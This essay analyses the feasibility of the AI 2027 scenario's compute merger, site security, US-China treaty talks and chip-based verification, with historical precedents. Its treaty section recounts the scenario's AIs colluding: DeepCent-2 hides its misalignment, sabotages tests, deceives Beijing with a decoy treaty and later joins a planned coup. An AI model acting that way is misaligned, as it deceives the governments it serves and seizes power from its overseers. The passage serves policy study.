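The President would need the owners' records to count the chips, because even specialists struggle to do so from outside. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the estimate for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, from 509,000 to 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's pages also differ on which site is the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 second at 946. Another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246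 megawatts.

Existing customers are harder to deal with. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. A rival with the same split could stop its research in a day, but businesses would still depend on the rest of its compute. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Many customers would also struggle to find a new supplier, because the price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30% by May 2026 and the merger would take more chips off the market.

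OpenBrain could serve those customers itself, using its own models on the same machines. It would then have 50% of the world's compute, but much less would be available for research.

OpenBrain could take over operating control quickly if it kept the current technicians, as the government kept most railway managers in 1917. With no time for security clearances, it would also have to limit access to its models to very few people.

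Software is a bigger problem because the rivals use different chips. Google's own chips, called TPUs, provide almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's New Carlisle site runs on Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers have to adapt programs written for Nvidia chips before they run well on either. Anthropic already uses all three types, so its staff could help. Even so, Anthropic took weeks to find and fix three faults, two of them involving TPUs, that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

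In AI 2027, DeepCent has similar trouble with its mixture of chips and solves most of the problem "within a month or so" with help from its stolen copy of Agent-2. By the scenario's own estimate, then, the software work would take all of November.

### Access is not the same as one training run

OpenBrain could use a rival's site without connecting it closely to its own sites. Dean expects the leading company to use about 35% of its compute for experiments in 2027 and 20% for generating training data. Much of this work splits into separate jobs that can run in different places. Staff would have to copy the model to each site, but copying a 10-terabyte model, the size of Agent-3, would take only a little over two hours on a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

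In a single training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange updates to the same model. If one group is slow or poorly connected, the others have to wait. In the scenario, OpenBrain has spent billions of dollars on fibre-optic cables so that its campuses can work almost as if they were next door. Its rivals' campuses would not have the same links to OpenBrain's. Renting spare cable on existing routes might take weeks or months, and laying cable on new routes would usually take longer.

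Combining different kinds of chips in one training run is even harder. OpenBrain would probably do better to keep its main training run on its own campuses and send experiments to the new sites. A large site such as New Carlisle could also host a separate training run. This way, the merger could help OpenBrain's research well before anyone built a single giant cluster.

### Recent deals between AI companies

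By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. The deal also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. It is the closest precedent for the merger, because one AI developer rented an entire working site to a rival. But xAI did so voluntarily and kept most of Colossus 2 for its own work. OpenBrain would need about 20 deals the size of Colossus 1 at once.

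Other deals give a better idea of timing. In November 2025 OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon that let it use some chips immediately, with the full capacity due by the end of 2026, almost 14 months later. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its agreement with Amazon, aiming to bring one gigawatt of Trainium chips into use by the end of the year, about eight months later.

Those deals depend partly on new equipment, which takes time to install. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into use in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. OpenBrain would skip this step because its rivals' chips are already running. So getting a first site within days of signing seems realistic, although dozens of sites would compete for the same engineers.

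### A worked example

The most detailed count of sites is for 31 March 2026, when the world had about 20.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Of these, 5.2 million were at sites in Epoch's database. To go from 20% to 50% of the world total, a company would have to acquire about 6 million more.

Epoch AI lists 18 working American sites that Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI used on that date. These sites held about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of the world total. The other 2.9 million would have to come from sites that Epoch doesn't track, which are mostly smaller. If these averaged 100,000 H100-equivalents each, OpenBrain would need 29 of them, or 47 sites in all. To finish in 30 days, it would have to take over more than three sites every two days.

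The number of sites might not change much by late 2027, because the record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, only slightly faster than the world's total compute grew in 2025.

The estimate of the switch's speed assumes that half the acquired compute does research, half serves customers, and OpenBrain's software already works on half the chips in each group. The software assumption may be generous, since DeepMind and Anthropic, which rely heavily on TPUs and Trainium, use 63% of the four rivals' compute. The percentages in the first four rows are assumptions about how much of each group OpenBrain could use for itself.

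| Part of the acquired compute | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, familiar chips | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Research, other chips | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Customers, familiar chips | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Customers, other chips | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Average of the four equal parts | 28% | 73% | 93% |
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | 28% | 42% | 48% |

The last row comes from a simple sum:

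OpenBrain's share = 20% + (30% × fraction switched)

The President could speed this up by letting OpenBrain cut customers off immediately. If the machines those customers had been using then switched as fast as the research machines, OpenBrain would have about a third of the world's compute after 30 days. Unfamiliar chips would still keep its share well below 50%.

A late merger would weaken the advantage that the President wanted, but wouldn't remove it. In December, OpenBrain would have 28% of the world's compute, nearly three times DeepCent's share of about 10%, instead of five times. By early February it would have about four times as much as DeepCent.

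### How long wartime and emergency conversions took

Companies have switched to urgent government work before. The table's times to first and full output both start from the order or official launch.

| Conversion | Order or launch | First output | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| American car factories | January 1942 | About 3 months, for Cadillac's tanks | Nearly 2 years, for US munitions as a whole |
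| Ford's Willow Run bomber plant | Spring 1941 | About 18 months | About 3 years |
| General Motors' ventilators | 27 March 2020 | 3 weeks | About 5 months |
| Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme | 15 May 2020 | 7 months | About 13 months, for 300 million doses given |

Cadillac delivered its first light tank 55 days after its last civilian car. It had prepared before the order, and the tank used Cadillac's own engines and automatic transmission. Ford had to build a huge new factory at Willow Run and learn to make bombers, and it didn't reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944.

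General Motors moved fastest because it used an existing ventilator designed by a smaller company, Ventec. It shipped the first machines in April and finished an order of 30,000 around the end of August. Operation Warp Speed saved time by paying companies to make vaccine doses before trials had shown that the vaccines worked. OpenBrain could likewise save time by adapting its software while the rivals were still moving their customers.

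Switching a data centre to new work should be faster than any of these conversions, because a chip can run a different program without new machinery. For OpenBrain, 30 days to first use looks easy, and 180 days to nearly full use looks quick but believable. The factory conversions are more comparable to the security work, some of which requires construction.

### Securing the new sites

AI 2027 rates OpenBrain's security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines five security levels (SLs) by which attackers each level should usually stop.

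| Level | Attackers it should stop | When OpenBrain reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Before 2026 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | By early 2026 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | By mid-2026 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Partly, during 2027 |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | "SL4–5" by December 2027 |

An SL5 attacker might have a budget of $1 billion and 1,000 experts. To resist one, a company would need measures such as isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data and hardware checked for tampering. RAND expected protection against the most capable attackers to require years of much greater investment. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes RAND's finding that companies might be unable to stop the most capable states without government help. OpenBrain would have that help, but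 rebuilding dozens of commercial data centres would still take time.

Approval alone can take months. Microsoft announced in December 2020 that it had finished building data centres for the US government's top-secret work. They opened to customers eight months later, in August 2021, after official security checks. Microsoft had designed those sites for secret work, whereas OpenBrain would be adapting sites that outside customers had been using.

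AI 2027 gives China much longer for a similar task. The Chinese government starts moving DeepCent to one secure site in mid-2026, and DeepCent operates entirely from there by December 2027, about 18 months later. OpenBrain has about one month to secure its rivals' sites across the United States.

OpenBrain's quickest security fix also conflicts with the merger. Earlier in 2027, it closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections so that stealing Agent-3 would take more than three months. For a 10-terabyte file, that limits a thief to about 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections. The merger then requires OpenBrain to get its latest model into nearly 50 new sites. It could send a finished model on guarded drives in a day or two, but a training run spread across several sites would need the fast links that make theft easier.

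A better plan would be to secure a few large sites first. In March 2026, the six largest American sites used by the four rivals held about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the world total. Adding only those sites would bring OpenBrain's share to 31%. The six sites could have guards, tighter staff access and fewer outside connections by December, but they would fall well short of SL5. The other sites could run small experiments and serve customers with older models.

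If OpenBrain instead put Safer-1 on every site in November, China would only have to break into the least secure site to steal it. DeepCent could then run the same model, and OpenBrain's remaining lead would be mostly its extra compute.

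## Negotiating an agreement between the United States and China

In the slowdown ending, diplomats fail to reach a deal in December 2027, and two AI systems negotiate the treaty seven months later. Human diplomats have sometimes finished arms-control agreements in less than seven months, but most of those agreements were narrow and followed years of earlier talks. In 2026 the real US and Chinese governments agreed only to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents.

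### The attempt that fails

By December, AI systems do all the AI research in both countries, so China expects OpenBrain to gain an unbeatable lead from its extra compute. China's leaders want both countries to slow down and are considering war if they can't get a slowdown. They were already preparing to invade Taiwan.

The diplomats in AI 2027 consider three options besides war and doing nothing. Both countries could pause AI development. They could merge their research into one international project, like the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite consortium Intelsat. Or they could set up a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to monitor whether models are aligned and what harm they could do.

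Governments took years to create the bodies that the diplomats have in mind. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in December 1949, and the convention that founded CERN took effect in September 1954. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. Intelsat began work under interim agreements in August 1964, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. Of the three options, only a pause could plausibly start within the scenario's schedule, because the two governments could order it before building an institution to run it.

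The closest historical attempt at joint control of a dangerous technology failed within months. In June 1946 the United States proposed to put nuclear weapons and the most dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed. The United States and China would likewise have to settle who gives up what first when negotiating over OpenBrain's compute.

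### Why a shared danger may not be enough

Kokotajlo and colleagues blame the December failure on pride and distrust. A simple bargaining model, based on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, suggests another cause. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points in total. Each country compares a deal with what it expects to get by racing, minus what it expects the race to cost it through war or loss of control over AI. A deal is possible only if

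(US share from racing − US cost) + (China's share from racing − China's cost) ≤ 100

If the United States expects to win 80 of 100 points in a race and China expects to win 50, at least one of them is too optimistic. If each also expects the race to do it 10 points of harm, the United States won't accept less than 70 and China won't accept less than 40. Those minimums add up to 110, so no split satisfies both. If each expects 20 points of harm instead, the minimums fall to 60 and 30, and any deal that gives the United States between 60 and 70 points would work.

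Greater fear of disaster or agreement about who is winning can make a deal possible. In December the two governments probably have neither. Their AI models are equally good, which lets China hope to catch up, while the compute gap gives the United States a reason to wait for a better position. The theoretical model also leaves out a difficulty that Fearon emphasised, which is that a country that expects to become stronger can't easily promise not to ask for better terms later.

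### The deal that the AI systems make

An ordinary agreement would be easier to reach in the summer of 2028 than in the previous December. By summer both countries have robot factories and new weapons, so they would lose more in a war. OpenBrain's hacking was slowing China's progress by 40% in February, which makes the American lead harder to deny. An American election is four months away, and the public wants a deal. Leaders on both sides are also used to taking advice from their AI systems.

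Unlike an ordinary agreement, the one in the slowdown ending involves a deal between the two countries' AIs. China's model, DeepCent-2, secretly tells OpenBrain's Safer-4 that it is misaligned and doesn't care about China. DeepCent-2 wants computing power and other resources so that it can pursue research forever. The two systems agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 is willing to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

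The two systems then write a public treaty, which AI 2027 calls a "decoy". Under it, both countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that will enforce the treaty and, secretly, the hidden bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything.

The US President therefore approves the treaty knowing that DeepCent-2, China's most trusted adviser, has betrayed China. Beijing approves it unaware of the betrayal, and around 2030 the AI systems remove the Chinese government in a coup they have planned for years. Human negotiators could not have offered these terms, because they would have had to offer China's leaders something they wanted in exchange for their consent, while DeepCent-2 would sell those leaders out "for a song".

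Human negotiators might still have managed something like the public half of the agreement. AI 2027 gives few of its terms, except that both countries get practically everything they want, so it is hard to judge how much bargaining it would have taken. The June summit gives a better idea of what was missing. US diplomats tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model's weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, and the Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests.

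If Chinese leaders had believed the evidence, they would have had the same reason to slow down that the Oversight Committee had in October. Testing methods that both countries had developed and tried before the crisis might have convinced them. It was probably too late to invent such methods at a summit, when DeepCent-2 might already have controlled the computers that would run the tests.

### How long arms-control agreements have taken

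Each duration in the table starts at the first serious talks on that agreement. The starting date is partly a matter of judgement, because governments had often discussed the general idea for years.

| Agreement | First serious talks | Signed or agreed | Took effect | Talks to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 12 November 1921 | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 | 3 months |
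| US–Soviet hotline | 12 December 1962, a US proposal | 20 June 1963 | Same day, with the line working from 30 August | 6 months |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 31 October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 4 years and 9 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 30 November 1981 | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 6 years |
| New START, on long-range nuclear weapons | May 2009 | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 11 months |
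| Interim nuclear deal with Iran | March 2013, in secret | 24 November 2013 | 20 January 2014 | 8 months |
| Final nuclear deal with Iran | February 2014 | 14 July 2015 | 18 October 2015 | 17 months |
| Framework on Syria's chemical weapons | 12 September 2013 | 14 September 2013 | 27 September 2013, with UN Security Council backing | 2 days |

Diplomats reached four of these eight agreements within nine months, the time from the leak to the treaty in the slowdown ending. Only two, the hotline and the Syrian framework, also took effect within nine months of the first talks. The list makes success look more likely than it is, because it includes only agreements that took effect. Talks on reducing armies in central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement, and SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons signed in 1979, never entered into force.

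The hotline was quick to negotiate because it only let the two governments exchange messages by teleprinter in a crisis. Neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is the best precedent for the scenario's timing. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments in October 1962, and they signed the treaty a little over nine months later. The last round of talks, in Moscow, took ten days. But negotiators had been working on a ban since 1958. The hardest part was agreeing on how many inspections a year would be enough to catch secret underground explosions. The United States wanted at least seven, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They never agreed, and finished the treaty by banning tests everywhere except underground, so neither country had to let inspectors in.

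The Washington Naval Treaty was much more ambitious. It set the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, saved months of manoeuvring by naming on the first day the ships each country should scrap. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and knew the lowest ratio its negotiators would accept. Japan agreed to a smaller fleet partly because it could not afford to outbuild the United States, and partly because the Americans and British promised not to add fortifications to most of their western Pacific bases. Everyone could see battleships under construction, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

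A US–China deal could likewise fix the ratio of American to Chinese compute and give China something in return. But data centres are easier to hide than battleships, and China would have to believe that a ratio in America's favour wouldn't leave it defenceless. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than America's, announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty.

Coercion produced the fastest agreement in the table. After a nerve gas attack near Damascus in August 2013, President Obama threatened to strike Syria. American and Russian diplomats agreed on a framework in three days of talks, helped by a treaty that already banned chemical weapons and an organisation that employed inspectors. The United States couldn't put that kind of pressure on China, which has nuclear weapons and in the scenario is already hinting that it might go to war.

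The interim deal with Iran seems the most useful model. Iran froze the most worrying parts of its nuclear programme for six months in exchange for limited sanctions relief. Both sides could reverse these steps, and they left the hardest questions for later. The final deal took another 17 months of talks.

Agreements that required intrusive inspections usually took longer to negotiate. The INF Treaty, which let each superpower inspect the other's missile bases, took six years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out. New START also included inspections but took only 11 months, because the negotiators could reuse definitions and procedures from a 1991 treaty. The United States and China have no comparable text on AI to reuse.

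### Treaty or executive agreement

AI 2027 has both governments accept the treaty in July 2028 and begin replacing chips, but it doesn't mention the Senate. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took about two months from signature to entry into force, and New START took ten. At the test ban's pace, an AI treaty would take effect in September, during an election campaign.

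The President can avoid this wait with an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law without the Senate's consent. Most American international agreements are executive agreements. If the President acts alone, the agreement can take effect the day it is signed, as the hotline agreement did. He can also ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as President Nixon did with a 1972 agreement on Soviet and American missiles. That agreement took effect about four months after he signed it.

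The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 makes the quickest route legally doubtful. It bars the government from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. It is debatable whether AI chips are armaments. But by July 2028 in the scenario, the chips are running systems that design weapons and advise the government, so a President would have a weak case for claiming that limiting them had no military significance.

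A government can also make a purely political commitment with no legal force, as the United States did in the 2015 Iran deal. Congress still passed a law giving itself 60 days to review the deal, and President Trump abandoned it in May 2018, less than three years after it took effect. A formal treaty is harder to leave but not permanent. Trump withdrew the United States from the INF Treaty in 2019 after the required six months' notice.

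In the scenario, the President leaves office about six months after the deal, so Beijing would have to consider whether his successor would keep it. The new chips would partly solve this problem, because Consensus-1 would go on enforcing the terms whoever was President. But this would work only once enough of the chips were in place, and in October they are still a minority. The Vice President wins the election, which keeps the same party in power, but real Chinese negotiators could not count on that in July.

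### What the two governments agreed in 2026

In reality, the United States and China began talks on AI well before they do in the slowdown ending. Their officials held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2026 the main American negotiator was the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 20 September he proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks would not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has most consistently wanted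 to reopen those controls, so the talks excluded the American concession most likely to interest it.

Five days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on the channel and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, which would meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

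Agreeing on these details is harder than announcing the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought one likely trigger for such a notification would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

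In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. If they did this well, they would have some of the common ground on testing that the scenario's delegations lack at their June summit.

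Six days later the US government announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. AI 2027 has the United States tighten export controls after the December talks fail, whereas the actual US government announced its limits three days before a summit.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. By then the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, but it was still unclear what the system would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The meeting came 55 days after the White House announced the channel. In 1963, the hotline between Washington and Moscow was working 71 days after the United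 States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement to set it up.

Both governments described the meeting warmly. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control.

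The more specific claims came from the American side afterwards. On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The reported agreement resembles the one Biden and Xi made two years earlier, extended from nuclear weapons to other military decisions.

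Trump also announced that day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the guardrails would apply. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

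Neither government has offered to slow AI development, whereas in the scenario China asks for a mutual slowdown. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China talks more about safety, but its policy is to spread AI as fast as it can. Its State Council's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

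The next chance for the presidents to talk is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian news report. But on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, as the Greek news site MyPortal reported. The presidents already have trade issues to settle there, because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 and they have not finished a planned round of tariff cuts.

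Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The Shenzhen meeting added broader promises but no public text, which does little to contradict him. Other experts VOA interviewed suggested more modest goals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said the most realistic one was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

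McGuire's argument applies even more strongly to December 2027 in the scenario, when the two leading models are about equal. But he was describing the relationship between the United States and China in 2026. A bad enough scare could change it, as the Cuban missile crisis changed US–Soviet relations.

### Plan A and the bargaining objection

*AI 2040: Plan A*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a recommendation, unlike AI 2027. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that their AI companies share everything they learn, but not their models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work.

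Plan A gives governments much more time than the slowdown ending does. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner then carries out their campaign plan.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides would accept. Under the plan, China would gain access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. He thinks these concessions would make the deal attractive to Beijing but unacceptable to Washington. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would see the agreement as a way to hold China back. Better verification could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but it couldn't make the terms acceptable.

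The events of 2026 partly support Friedman's objection. Greer kept export controls out of the talks, and Trump said in November that he would sell China only older chips, or none at all. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, said the United States aims to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Friedman expects Beijing to resent that kind of deal.

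Friedman also disputes that China's leaders will change their minds once they understand superintelligence. They might understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI industry that they control to a stronger international one that exposes secrets and limits the Communist Party's power. He argues that courts, Congress, private owners and the Senate's role in treaties would slow an American President down.

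Friedman reports that Plan A's individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. Multiplying the chance of adoption by the remaining 52% gives about a 2–8% chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it largely intact for a decade. Kokotajlo told Axios that he thinks it is right to recommend a good policy even to people who probably won't listen.

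He also now thinks serious regulation at home should probably come before a deal with China. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, he said he might regret writing a scenario in which nothing important happens before the deal. American hawks will say that the United States can't act until China does, but he believes China is more likely to agree once the United States has begun regulating its own companies. He was encouraged that AI workers had called for the power to slow development and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly supported them.

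This answers part of the objection, because a country that already restricts its own companies has shown that it means what it says, and its inspectors would have had some practice. But it doesn't settle who would hold the lead under the agreement, and the United States might give up some of its bargaining power before getting anything in return. In the bargaining example, Kokotajlo expects both countries to realise that the race could harm them far more than they thought, which would make a deal possible. Friedman argues that they would still have to find a division that both could accept and keep accepting as their relative power changed.

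Timing is another problem for Plan A. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A President who won that year's election would not take office until January 2029. Kokotajlo's preferred agreement would therefore probably come after the sharp speed-up in AI progress that he expects.

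Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as notifications, hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers, human control of nuclear decisions, and some relief from export controls if China meets conditions. The two governments have already begun several of these. These steps seem achievable within months, but none would slow an AI company.

### How long people would need

If the leak frightened both governments as much as the Cuban missile crisis did, they could issue a joint statement or set up an emergency channel within weeks. A temporary freeze on the largest training runs might take four to eight months to negotiate, judging by the interim Iran deal. Negotiators who started in December 2027 would then finish between April and August 2028, around the time of the scenario's treaty. They would need to leave the permanent balance of power out of the agreement and rely on existing verification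 methods.

A lasting agreement on both countries' chips would more likely take one and a half to three years. It would combine the intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty with the unequal shares of the Washington Naval Treaty, and diplomats would have no earlier AI treaty to copy. Even the shorter estimates assume that both leaders want an agreement from the start, but in December 2027 only China's leader does.

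## Verifying the agreement and replacing the chips

If both governments let inspectors in, checks on the largest data centres could start within days of an agreement. Replacing the chips would take much longer. Even if the design were already finished when the agreement was signed, the first new chips would probably reach data centres around January 2029, three months after AI 2027 has them making up a significant minority.

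### Four ways to check

When the diplomats first discuss a deal in December 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues list four ways the two countries could check on each other.

| Method | What it would show | How a country could cheat | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Large secret data centres or training runs | Hide a site, or guard it too well for spies | Already under way |
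| Switching chips off | That the declared chips aren't running | Keep other chips hidden | Days after inspectors arrive |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | What each chip is doing | Tamper with the device, or use chips without one | Months for weak versions, years for strong ones |
| AI lie detection | Whether officials believe their country is complying | Sabotage the detector, or keep officials in the dark | Unknown |

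Intelligence agencies can find the biggest data centres fairly easily because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think spies and satellites could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A government might hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of electricity, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

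Switching the chips off is the simplest thing to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines aren't drawing power. But both sides would give up a great deal, especially by the summer of 2028, when AI systems are directing factories and advising both governments. Each side would also assume that the other had kept some chips back. In AI 2027's example, a country that hides 5% of its compute can do AI research about 5% as fast as before. With Safer-3, which multiplies the pace of research by 200 in February 2028, that would still be ten times the ordinary human pace.

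Lie detectors would work only if both governments trusted them. China wouldn't trust one that American AIs had built, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one. Even a perfect detector would only show what a person believes. In July 2028 China's leaders sincerely believe that DeepCent-2 is loyal to them, so they would pass.

### Chips that report on themselves

That leaves hardware-enabled mechanisms, which AI 2027 relies on most. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because advanced AI requires it.

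The simplest mechanism shows where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up much. To defeat the test, the smuggler would have to extract the key and answer from a different machine.

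Nvidia had built optional software of this kind by December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled AI chips within 180 days of becoming law.

Location checks don't show what a chip is computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. A sealed box holds the chip and a small processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules. If someone opens the box, the chip stops working. The rules can change after installation. The devices could report on the chips and leave governments to respond, or they could block forbidden work directly.

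In AI 2027, the AI systems are confident that a scheme like this could work if each country helped design the devices, supervised their installation and sent regular inspectors to look for tampering. Human researchers in 2025 and 2026 were more cautious about how soon anyone could build it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the approach as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Scher (2025) explained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that current chips aren't secure enough because the country that the agreement is meant to restrain owns them, and its experts may be able to tamper with them.

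The most specific estimate comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and two co-authors at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They estimated that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government with a lot to lose if caught would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress over the following year, so they still expected the more secure mechanisms to take two to five years from late 2025.

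*Verification for International AI Governance*, a review from Oxford, is slightly more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require governments to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where they could check confidential computations without revealing them. Political obstacles might make the work take longer than these estimates. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for instance, covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

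The scenario's December 2027 order to fit all chips with hardware-enabled mechanisms, including location tracking, would therefore do less than it appears to. The President could sign such an order in a day, and software for locating chips might follow within weeks. But the owner of an existing chip can decline to install the update, and hardware changes would have to wait for new chips.

The order would also do little to reassure China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had "backdoors" that could track them or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied it. Chinese officials would probably be at least as suspicious of a device that the US government had designed alone, so the two countries would have to design the treaty's version together.

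### What the treaty requires

The July 2028 treaty goes further than any of these proposals, because the new chips can run only Consensus-1, the AI that will enforce the treaty. In August, factories start converting to make these chips, which both countries then install at the same pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the two sides can replace their most important chips first, which would discourage cheating fairly early.

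The countries need only a "supermajority" of chips on each side to run the new AI, so they don't have to find every old chip. After that, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines. AI 2027 doesn't give a number for the supermajority, but two-thirds is a reasonable reading.

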